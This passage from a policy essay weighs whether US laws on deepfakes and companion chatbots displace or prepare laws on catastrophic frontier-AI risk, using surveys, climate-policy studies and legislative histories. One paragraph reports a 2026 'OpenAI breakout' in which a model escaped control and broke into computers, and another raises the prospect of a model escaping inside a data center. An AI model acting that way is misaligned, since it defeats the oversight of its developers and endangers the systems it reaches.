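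This is a good reason to pass an effective deepfake law promptly, but a weaker reason to keep adding others, since a redundant law does nothing for her. It also doesn't show that possible victims of a catastrophe have no claim to protection. If the catastrophe came within ten years, most of the people it killed would be people already alive today, and the same girl could be one of them.

Laws on known harms are also easier to evaluate. A state can count removal requests and prosecutions, survey teenagers every year and repeal what doesn't work. A frontier law can't be tested this way, because a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether the law works. A cautious legislator therefore has reason to prefer laws that can be shown to fail.

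So far this advantage is mostly theoretical. The two Thorn surveys, in which 6% and then 4% of teenagers reported being victims, come close to what an evaluation would need, but the difference could easily come from the samples, and neither survey compares states with different laws. Frontier laws are also easier to check than the objection implies. Outsiders can see whether companies publish their frameworks, and auditors can test whether companies follow them and whether their models are secure against theft. These checks can't prove that a law prevents disasters, but they can show that it has failed if companies do nothing differently because of it.

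Early rules can also misfire when nobody yet understands the danger. The election laws did so even though their subject was vivid, so the problem isn't limited to laws on remote risks. It is probably best to begin with rules that produce information and are easy to change. Incident reporting and published safety plans are a small burden compared with a ban on release, and they would help a later legislature decide whether it needed one. This supports starting with something like SB 53, as well as the critics who think it shouldn't be the final law on the subject.

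The most fundamental objection is that the catastrophic scenarios are unlikely. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. That leaves time to adapt, and companies have their own reasons to keep people in control of systems they rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophe from a model pursuing the wrong goals as speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. If so, any estimate of the expected damage is also a guess, however large the damage would be. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening defenses against cyberattacks regardless of who launches them.

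The events of 2026 have weakened part of this argument. Since the OpenAI breakout in July, small-scale loss of control is no longer speculative. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general's lawsuits now cite the company's own admissions about such behavior. A model that breaks into computers is still a long way from one that causes mass death, and slow adoption might yet prevent the first from leading to the second. But someone who was unsure whether the probability of such a catastrophe was zero now has less reason to treat it as zero.

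Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather evidence about AI risks, including through transparency and reporting. So their view is a much stronger argument against licensing or a ban on release than against the frontier laws that states have passed. They disagree with supporters of SB 53 less about policy than about extinction.

### States and the national government

Putting visible harms first may make sense for a state but not for Congress. A small state that copies California's frontier law adds very little to what that law already does. Suppose the copy removed 0.01% of the catastrophic risk in the example, while a deepfake law prevented 10% of the deepfake harm to the state's own residents. If legislators counted only benefits to residents, the reversal probability would be 100% a year, so they would be right to pass the deepfake law first even if they thought a catastrophe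 was very likely.

State legislators might decide differently if they cared about people in other states. A deepfake law in a state with 2% of the country's population protects only that 2%, while a frontier law there protects everyone. Counting all Americans lowers the reversal probability from 100% to 2% a year. That is still high, but the drop shows that part of the states' preference for visible harms comes from whom they represent, not from a mistake about risk. The calculation also assumes that California's frontier law survives. Copying that law would be worth more if California repealed it or stopped enforcing it, and a state can add requirements that California lacks, as Illinois did with audits.

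That justification isn't available to Congress, because it represents the whole country. The federal government also controls exports, holds classified intelligence about weapons and can negotiate with other countries, so a federal law on frontier AI could plausibly remove far more of the risk than a state law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act already covers sexual deepfakes nationally, so another federal law on them would probably achieve less. Congress's position is therefore closer to the last row of the table, where priorities reverse at 0.01% a year, than to a small state's.

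California and New York are somewhere in between. Their laws reach most of the leading developers, and until Congress acts, no other American legislature can do as much about catastrophic risk. Leaving the subject to Congress would be much harder to defend in either state than in Wyoming.

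## Do visible-harm laws displace action on larger risks?

A legislature that can pass both a deepfake law and a frontier AI law needs to decide which matters more only if passing one makes the other less likely. This displacement could happen in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | How it would work | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Deepfakes and chatbots use up concern that people might otherwise have about catastrophe | Concern about catastrophic risk falls after people read about visible harms |
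| Satisfaction | After one AI law, people feel that the problem is in hand | Support for a frontier law falls when a chatbot law is on offer or has just passed |
| Time | Committees run out of days | A frontier bill that is ready for a vote loses its place to a bill on a visible harm |
| Trade | Supporters of a child-safety bill accept limits on frontier laws as its price | One package contains both, or a legislator changes her vote on one to get the other |

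### Does one worry crowd out another?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so concern about the environment falls when another worry grows. The 2008 recession seemed to support this, since people began to express more doubt that climate change was real or serious.

Climate concern hardly moved during the pandemic, which should have been a much harsher test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. They measured how serious people thought climate change was in four ways, and three of the measures did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's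 future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Attention to climate change did fall, however. The share of UK tweets in the sample containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following six months. This matters for AI legislation because state legislators tend to tweet about the same topics as their most engaged constituents. After a chatbot scandal, people could stay just as worried about catastrophic AI risk but talk about it less, and legislators would then hear less about it.

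The survey isn't decisive, because climate strikes and wildfires also made news between the two rounds and may have offset the pandemic's effect on climate worry. Climate change was also a familiar worry by 2019, and worry about losing control of AI might be easier to displace. A later review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites other research in which climate worry fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

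The closest test on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK in May
- 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Not every experiment included every rating.

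The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column allows for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
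| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short (p = 0.051) |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive. The seventh, a 0.42-point fall in their perceived impact, looks like distraction, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

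This is good evidence against the usual complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But for visible-harm laws to displace action on larger risks, stories about present harms would have to reduce concern about catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to test that. The effects could differ because learning that AI might end humanity could make readers warier of AI in general, whereas learning about deepfakes could convince them that AI's problems are the ordinary kind that police and courts can handle. The experiments did include people who read only about immediate risks and then rated existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so somebody could check for the reverse effect without a new study.

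Many people who work on AI risk think that worrying about one AI harm usually makes people more receptive to worries about others. A parent who hears that a chatbot encouraged a boy toward suicide may conclude that companies can't control their products, and then find warnings about more powerful models easier to believe. Events in 2023 are consistent with this view. Warnings about extinction became news that spring, and President Biden's executive order on AI in October still dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. Arvind Narayanan, who doubts the catastrophic scenarios, has said that he was wrong to think they would distract from present harms.

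All of this evidence concerns distraction from visible harms, not from catastrophic ones. It is also of limited use for understanding legislators, who have to choose what goes on an agenda, whereas survey participants can give every danger a high score. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

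### A mild policy can weaken support for a strong one

Weber also described a *single-action bias*, in which people take one step against a danger and then stop, even if further steps would help. A legislator with this bias might vote for a chatbot law and feel that she had dealt with the risks of AI.

Experiments on climate policy give the best evidence that this kind of displacement can happen. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) asked people to imagine themselves as policymakers and decide whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Some could also adopt a "nudge", a mild policy that enrolls households in a green energy plan unless they opt out. In other versions, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied.

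| Experiment | Support for the tax, alone or first | Support for the tax with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 802 people online, tax described as more costly | | |
| – with a green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| – with a retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 70% | 60% |
| – after reading that the nudge achieves little | – | 72% |
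| – after reading that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes | – | 73% |

The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the nudge would achieve, and learning this did not significantly reduce their support for the nudge. The effect was smaller in a replication with 800 people, which found drops of about eight points that were not statistically significant, but the pooled result across the climate experiments is clear.

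Single-action bias doesn't explain the pattern well. People who considered the tax first were just as willing to support the nudge afterward, so they had no general objection to supporting two policies. Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without paying much.

How far this applies to AI depends on whether people see a chatbot law and a frontier law as answers to the same problem. The retirement nudge, which addressed a different problem from the carbon tax, had no effect on support for the tax. A chatbot law could reduce support for a frontier law, as the green nudge did for the carbon tax, if voters think of "regulating AI" as one task. It should have no such effect if they see chatbots as a child-safety problem and rogue models as a security problem. In the Annenberg polls, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too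 little to regulate AI did not fall between early 2026 and the summer, while states were passing chatbot laws. This gives no sign that the laws satisfied the demand for regulation, though few respondents probably knew about them.

Most voters also wouldn't notice the cost of a frontier law, so they need an excuse to avoid it less than they do with a carbon tax. Legislators do have a reason to avoid it, because companies may fight them. For them, the experiments suggest a different danger, that a mild law on catastrophic risk will weaken support for a strong one. Legislators in a state that already requires published safety frameworks may see less need for audits or a ban on dangerous releases. That displacement would result from the earlier law on catastrophic risk, not from a visible-harm law.

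Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to ask people whether they support a frontier AI law and offer half of them a chatbot law as well. It would be cheap, and running it with legislative staff would be more useful than another poll of the public.

### Competition for committee time

Displacement is plausible because state legislatures have limited time. A bill that runs out of time in Texas usually has to wait two years for the next regular session, and California's appropriations committees decide the fate of hundreds of bills in a single sitting. Limits on the number of bills matter less, because a California legislator who introduces one chatbot bill and one frontier bill has used only two of the 35 she is allowed.

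Gluck and colleagues named frontier bills in five states in 2025. Three of those states, California, New York and Michigan, have close to full-time legislatures, so frontier bills may need more time than a short session allows. But these three states are also large, with more staff and more technology companies, and the pattern doesn't show that deepfake bills took time away from frontier bills. In states where nobody introduced a frontier bill, a crowded calendar can't have kept one from a vote, although busy legislators may have decided not to write one. Evidence of displacement would be a frontier bill that had enough votes but never reached the floor because a bill on a visible harm went first. There is no well-documented case of this in any state.

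The U.S. Senate came closest to this kind of displacement in the summer of 2026. In May, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told parents rallying at the Capitol that protecting children came before anything else (The Washington Times, 2026). IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that he was also considering a July 29 markup of AI bills, a session to amend and vote on them. The committee met on August 5 instead. Its agenda listed five bills on children and the internet and none on frontier models, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026). Four advanced, including bills on chatbots and AI toys, while the fifth, on age checks for pornography sites, stalled for lack of a quorum (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

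Stan reported that Cruz had canceled an earlier markup on frontier AI because he wanted to focus on child safety, which would be a case of displacement. According to Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown*, senators were also still negotiating over safety testing and government oversight, which is another likely reason for the delay. They had still not published a text in mid-September. The child-safety bills may therefore have taken up markup time that the frontier bill wasn't ready to use, in which case they barely delayed it.

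A shortage of committee time was also a bigger constraint than a lack of interest among legislators. While senators were preparing the child-safety package in July, other members of Congress introduced several bills on frontier AI. One of them, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

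Supporters of visible-harm laws are short of floor time too, and fights over other AI bills can displace theirs. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025, and Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) warned that the fight could make it harder to return to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make online platforms do more to protect minors. In June 2026, two senators tried to attach a bill on sexual deepfakes to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

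### Child safety in exchange for preemption

The most concrete way visible-harm laws could displace action on larger risks is through a political trade, because one has been proposed. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to support KOSA and other bills Congress wanted in return for federal preemption of some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The other bills included the NO FAKES Act, which deals with unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

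The offer made political sense. Advocacy groups and state lawmakers had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, and many of them cared mainly about children. President Trump's December 2025 executive order had already proposed sparing state child-safety laws from preemption. If child-safety advocates also got a federal law, they would have less reason to defend state laws on frontier models, and supporters of the frontier-model laws would lose their most popular allies.

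Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the talks. She had been the main obstacle to the 2025 moratorium. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, she negotiated a shorter, narrower version of it, then withdrew her support a day later. Her office said the new package would not preempt every state law on AI or child safety.

It was never clear that the deal would override state frontier laws. Blackburn's office described it as "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposed it. If that meant overriding state laws only on the subjects in the package, frontier laws could have survived, while state laws on children's safety might have been at risk. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state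 laws. The White House was divided over how broad the preemption should be, and the House and Senate disagreed about what KOSA should require. Cruz said in July that he would expect to support a version with narrow preemption, according to NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have survived.

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 separated the two kinds of law more clearly. For three years, it would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Most chatbot laws would probably have survived. But the sponsors said that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call.

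The draft's sponsors were exchanging state frontier laws for a stricter federal one, not sacrificing them to protect laws on visible harms such as child-safety laws. Large developers would have needed outside verification twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. Fines could have reached $1 million for each day of a violation, while New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million in total. But the federal center overseeing these rules would have lost its authority after three years, and states could not have added rules of their own in the meantime. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

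The White House could repeat its offer in 2027. A child-safety bill will probably still need the president's signature, and he could ask for preemption in exchange. If legislators who had opposed preemption voted for such a package, and it overrode state frontier laws without replacing them, a visible-harm law would clearly have displaced protection against catastrophic risk.

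## Do visible-harm laws build capacity to govern larger risks?

A child-safety law could also make a frontier law easier to pass or enforce by training people and creating institutions that a frontier regulator could use. There is little sign that this has happened yet. The most promising candidate is California's requirement that outside auditors check children's chatbots, but the first audits are not due until January 2029.

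### What a law can leave behind

| Left behind | Best example so far | Use to a frontier regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Lawyers in state attorneys general's offices | Some, though they can't test a model for dangerous abilities |
| Investigative powers | California's attorney general can obtain chatbot audits for cause | Little, because the power covers only child safety |
| Incident reporting | Complaint systems in New York and California | Little, because the reports come from users |
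| Auditors | California's chatbot audits | Potentially a lot |
| Tested definitions | "Companion chatbot" | Almost none |
| Experienced sponsors | Legislators who have negotiated with AI companies | Yes, if they take up the subject |
| Coalitions | Parents' and youth groups | Only if they want the same rules |

A takedown rule produces almost nothing on this list. To enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act against a platform, the Federal Trade Commission has to check whether the platform removed an image in time, which doesn't require anyone at the agency to know how to examine an AI model.

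Officials could learn more from chatbot laws, but only if the laws give the state work to do. In 2025 the California Legislature's analysts expected a version of SB 243 to have "minor and absorbable costs" for one state department, so that version probably paid for no new staff there. The 2026 bills were more ambitious at first. Under the June version of AB 2023, the twin of SB 1119, the attorney general would have written rules for auditors, published a yearly report on their findings and given researchers access to anonymized audit data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The Legislature's analysts estimated that writing the rules would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, perhaps enough to pay for one or two lawyers.

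The signed text of SB 1119 on GovBuddy has none of these provisions. The company hires and pays its own auditor. The attorney general gets a summary and can demand the full report only for cause. Most of the expertise will therefore develop in audit firms rather than in government, although a frontier regulator could later hire from those firms.

AB 1405, California's new law on a register of AI auditors, may turn out to be more useful. SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section. The version that applies if AB 1405 takes effect omits the rules on auditors' independence and competence, presumably because AB 1405 supplies such rules for AI audits in general. A law on frontier AI could also rely on such general rules.

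Audits for visible harms and audits for catastrophic risks overlap in part. An auditor of a children's chatbot has to describe how the company tested its safeguards, whether it follows its own policies and which senior staff are responsible for them. An auditor of a frontier developer would cover much the same things, but would also need different specialists to judge whether thieves could steal a model, or whether a test for knowledge of biological weapons is sound.

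CalChamber's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), from business groups that opposed the bill's audit provisions, objected that the market for AI audits was still insufficient. Those groups have an interest in saying so, but the laws' timetables suggest they have a point. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, Illinois's frontier audits don't start until 2028, which gives specialists about a year and a half to build expertise. Since Illinois's audits start before California's are due, auditors may well learn on frontier models before applying the lessons to chatbots.

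The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 1119's audit rules also seems to come from SB 53, a year earlier. It is a round number, so the match could be a coincidence.

California divides reports about AI among three offices. From July 2027, chatbot companies must report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention. The attorney general must have a system for consumer complaints about chatbots by 2028, and frontier developers report safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's chatbot law also creates a public complaint website, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Complaint systems work only when a user notices that something has gone wrong, and there may be no user to notice if a model escapes its developer's control inside the company's own data center.

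The two kinds of law overlap mainly in who enforces them. Attorneys general enforce all three frontier laws and many of the chatbot laws. Lawyers who spend two years fighting OpenAI over teenagers' conversations will learn how such a company tests its products and records what it finds. But the eight states suing OpenAI rely on ordinary consumer protection law, as Levy reports, so they don't need a chatbot law to gain that experience. Rulemaking is a better example of what a new law adds. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules in August 2026 that may shape how the state enforces its chatbot law, according to Tobey and colleagues.

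### Policy sequencing

The idea that a popular law can prepare the way for a stricter one comes from climate policy. Many economists regard a price on carbon as the best way to cut emissions, but it imposes visible costs and has strong opponents. Meckling and colleagues (2015), in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, argued that governments should start with something easier:

1. The government supports clean energy, for example with subsidies or a requirement that utilities buy renewable power. The benefits go to a small number of well-organized companies and investors.
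2. Those companies grow and gain political influence.
3. They then support a carbon price, which penalizes the polluting companies they compete with.

They summarized this as "Carrots buy sticks," a line quoted by E&E News. In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle and colleagues extended the argument, using Germany and California as cases. An early measure can help with any of four obstacles to a stricter one: its cost, opposition from those who would lose from it, weak institutions, and the fear that other places will benefit without contributing. For example, subsidies for solar panels helped make panels cheaper, which lowered the cost of a later limit on emissions.

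Plans for cap-and-trade, a system of tradable emission permits, failed in Australia and the U.S. Congress. Meckling told E&E News that a lack of strong local policies to build on may have been part of the reason. Those failures fit the theory but barely test it, because a proper test needs places that took the first step but not the second, such as Texas. It adopted a renewable-energy requirement in 1999 and became the leading state for wind power, but it has never put a price on carbon.

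Later research suggests two conditions that Texas did not meet. *The decarbonization bargain* argues that a country's mix of industries affects its climate policy, and that the fossil-fuel coalition began to split when carbon-intensive companies that could clean up their production switched sides. *Building winning climate coalitions* notes that U.S. successes have come particularly in liberal-leaning states. A clean-energy industry may not be enough where oil and gas companies remain powerful and the governing party supports them.

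Chatbot laws fit the sequencing argument poorly because they impose restrictions from the start instead of beginning with incentives. Auditors and companies that sell age checks are the closest equivalent to solar installers, since stricter laws would bring them business. Yet the California Society of Certified Public Accountants opposed the June version of AB 2023, even though it would have created yearly audits.

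AI companies that can comply cheaply may more closely resemble the manufacturers that switched sides on climate. OpenAI supported SB 1119, and it endorsed the three frontier laws' approach as the basis for a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. But it backed the Illinois bill months before SB 1119 became law, so having to comply with SB 1119 can't explain that endorsement. Chatbot laws are more likely to help with Pahle's third obstacle, weak institutions, by creating a supply of auditors.

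### Do states with chatbot laws also pass frontier laws?

If chatbot laws build capacity, states that have one should be more likely to pass a frontier law. Tobey and colleagues listed twelve states with chatbot laws in September 2026. New York has since passed a second one, which doesn't change the number of states. Michigan's bill had passed only one chamber as of the November version of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so the table still seems accurate in early December.

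| | Frontier law | No frontier law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion-chatbot law | 2 (California, New York) | 10 | 12 |
| No companion-chatbot law | 1 (Illinois) | 37 | 38 |

Two of the twelve states with a chatbot law (17%) also have a frontier law, compared with one of the other 38 (3%). This is weak evidence for capacity building because it depends on only three states. If the three frontier laws were assigned to states at random, at least two would land among the twelve chatbot states 14% of the time.

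The result also changes with the definition of a chatbot law. An earlier version of the tracker, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), also includes laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Tobey and colleagues mention at least eight separate state laws on mental-health chatbots, including one in Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) treats the Illinois law as a borderline case because it regulates the use of AI in licensed therapy without defining chatbots.

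| Laws counted | States with one | Frontier states among them | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 12 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| Gluck and Fryc's wider list | 15 | 2 of 3 | 21% |
| Wider list plus mental-health chatbots | 20 | 3 of 3 | 6% |

Party control explains much of the association. All three states with a frontier law are among the sixteen that Democrats fully control. Eight of those sixteen are on the September list, and two of the eight have a frontier law, compared with one of the eight that are not on the list. If the three laws were distributed at random among the sixteen states, a split at least this favorable to the capacity-building theory would occur half the time.

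State size could account for some of it too, because all three frontier states are among the six most populous.

The order in which states passed these laws is even harder to reconcile with the idea that visible-harm laws build capacity. California's governor signed SB 53, the frontier law, two weeks before SB 243, the chatbot law. New York passed its first chatbot law before its frontier law, but both date from 2025, which left little time to learn from the first. Frontier laws seem instead to have built on earlier frontier laws. Illinois modeled its frontier law on California's and New York's, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). New York had already rewritten its law to match California's, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

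### Sponsors who worked on both

A legislator who has carried a chatbot bill knows what AI companies will object to and which provisions a governor is likely to reject. But in California, Senator Steve Padilla wrote the companion chatbot law, SB 243, while Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk (Governor of California, 2025). Wiener voted for SB 1119, a later chatbot bill, in two committees but was not one of its authors (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

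The best example is Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator. He sponsored a 2024 law against addictive social media feeds for children, then the Senate version of the RAISE Act in 2025. So he worked on a visible harm (though not one from chatbots or deepfakes) before he took up catastrophic risk. In 2026 he was the lead sponsor of a bill on chatbots in toys, which both houses passed. When Governor Hochul signed New York's new chatbot law, she presented it as building on the 2024 social media law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

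In Congress, Adam Schiff worked on bills about both visible AI harms and catastrophic risks in 2026. Neither man's record shows that his work on visible harms led to his work on catastrophic risks. A politician interested in technology would probably have taken up both anyway.

Many more legislators could now follow them. In its November tracker, the Future of Privacy Forum counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, while MultiState says there are only a handful of bills on catastrophic risk each session.

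### Mobilizing people through concrete harms

Some advocates want to use visible harms to build support for action on larger risks. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. It recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to make AI a more prominent issue, which should create "policy demand" for structural measures that also reduce larger risks.

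The first half of this strategy is plausible for harms to children, since Republicans introduced 46% of the chatbot bills that the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking early in 2026, and frontier bills badly need Republican support. The evidence is weaker for jobs, because widespread worry about job losses has produced few laws. People's stated views after reading a message may not predict whether they will call a legislator.

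The more serious objection is that people who join a campaign over chatbots may want different rules from those needed for larger risks. AB 2023's supporters included the Los Angeles Unified School District and the California Catholic Conference. The bill's age checks, time limits and parental controls would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control. A parent who gets those protections has no particular reason to go on to campaign for model security.

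Groups that agree about a harm can still disagree about the remedy. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which included independent audits. They halted it after other child-safety advocates and civil society groups criticized its contents and the process, according to the California State Assembly. Child advocates then split again over SB 1119, which Encode AI and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

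One organization can work on both kinds of harm, as Encode AI did by also co-sponsoring SB 53. Combining the two in a single bill has worked less well, and frontier bills that did so failed in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Parents and people worried about catastrophe probably have most in common on independent audits and liability, because either could cover both a chatbot that harms a child and a model that attacks a hospital. It would be much harder to keep parents in a campaign to limit how fast companies develop more capable models.
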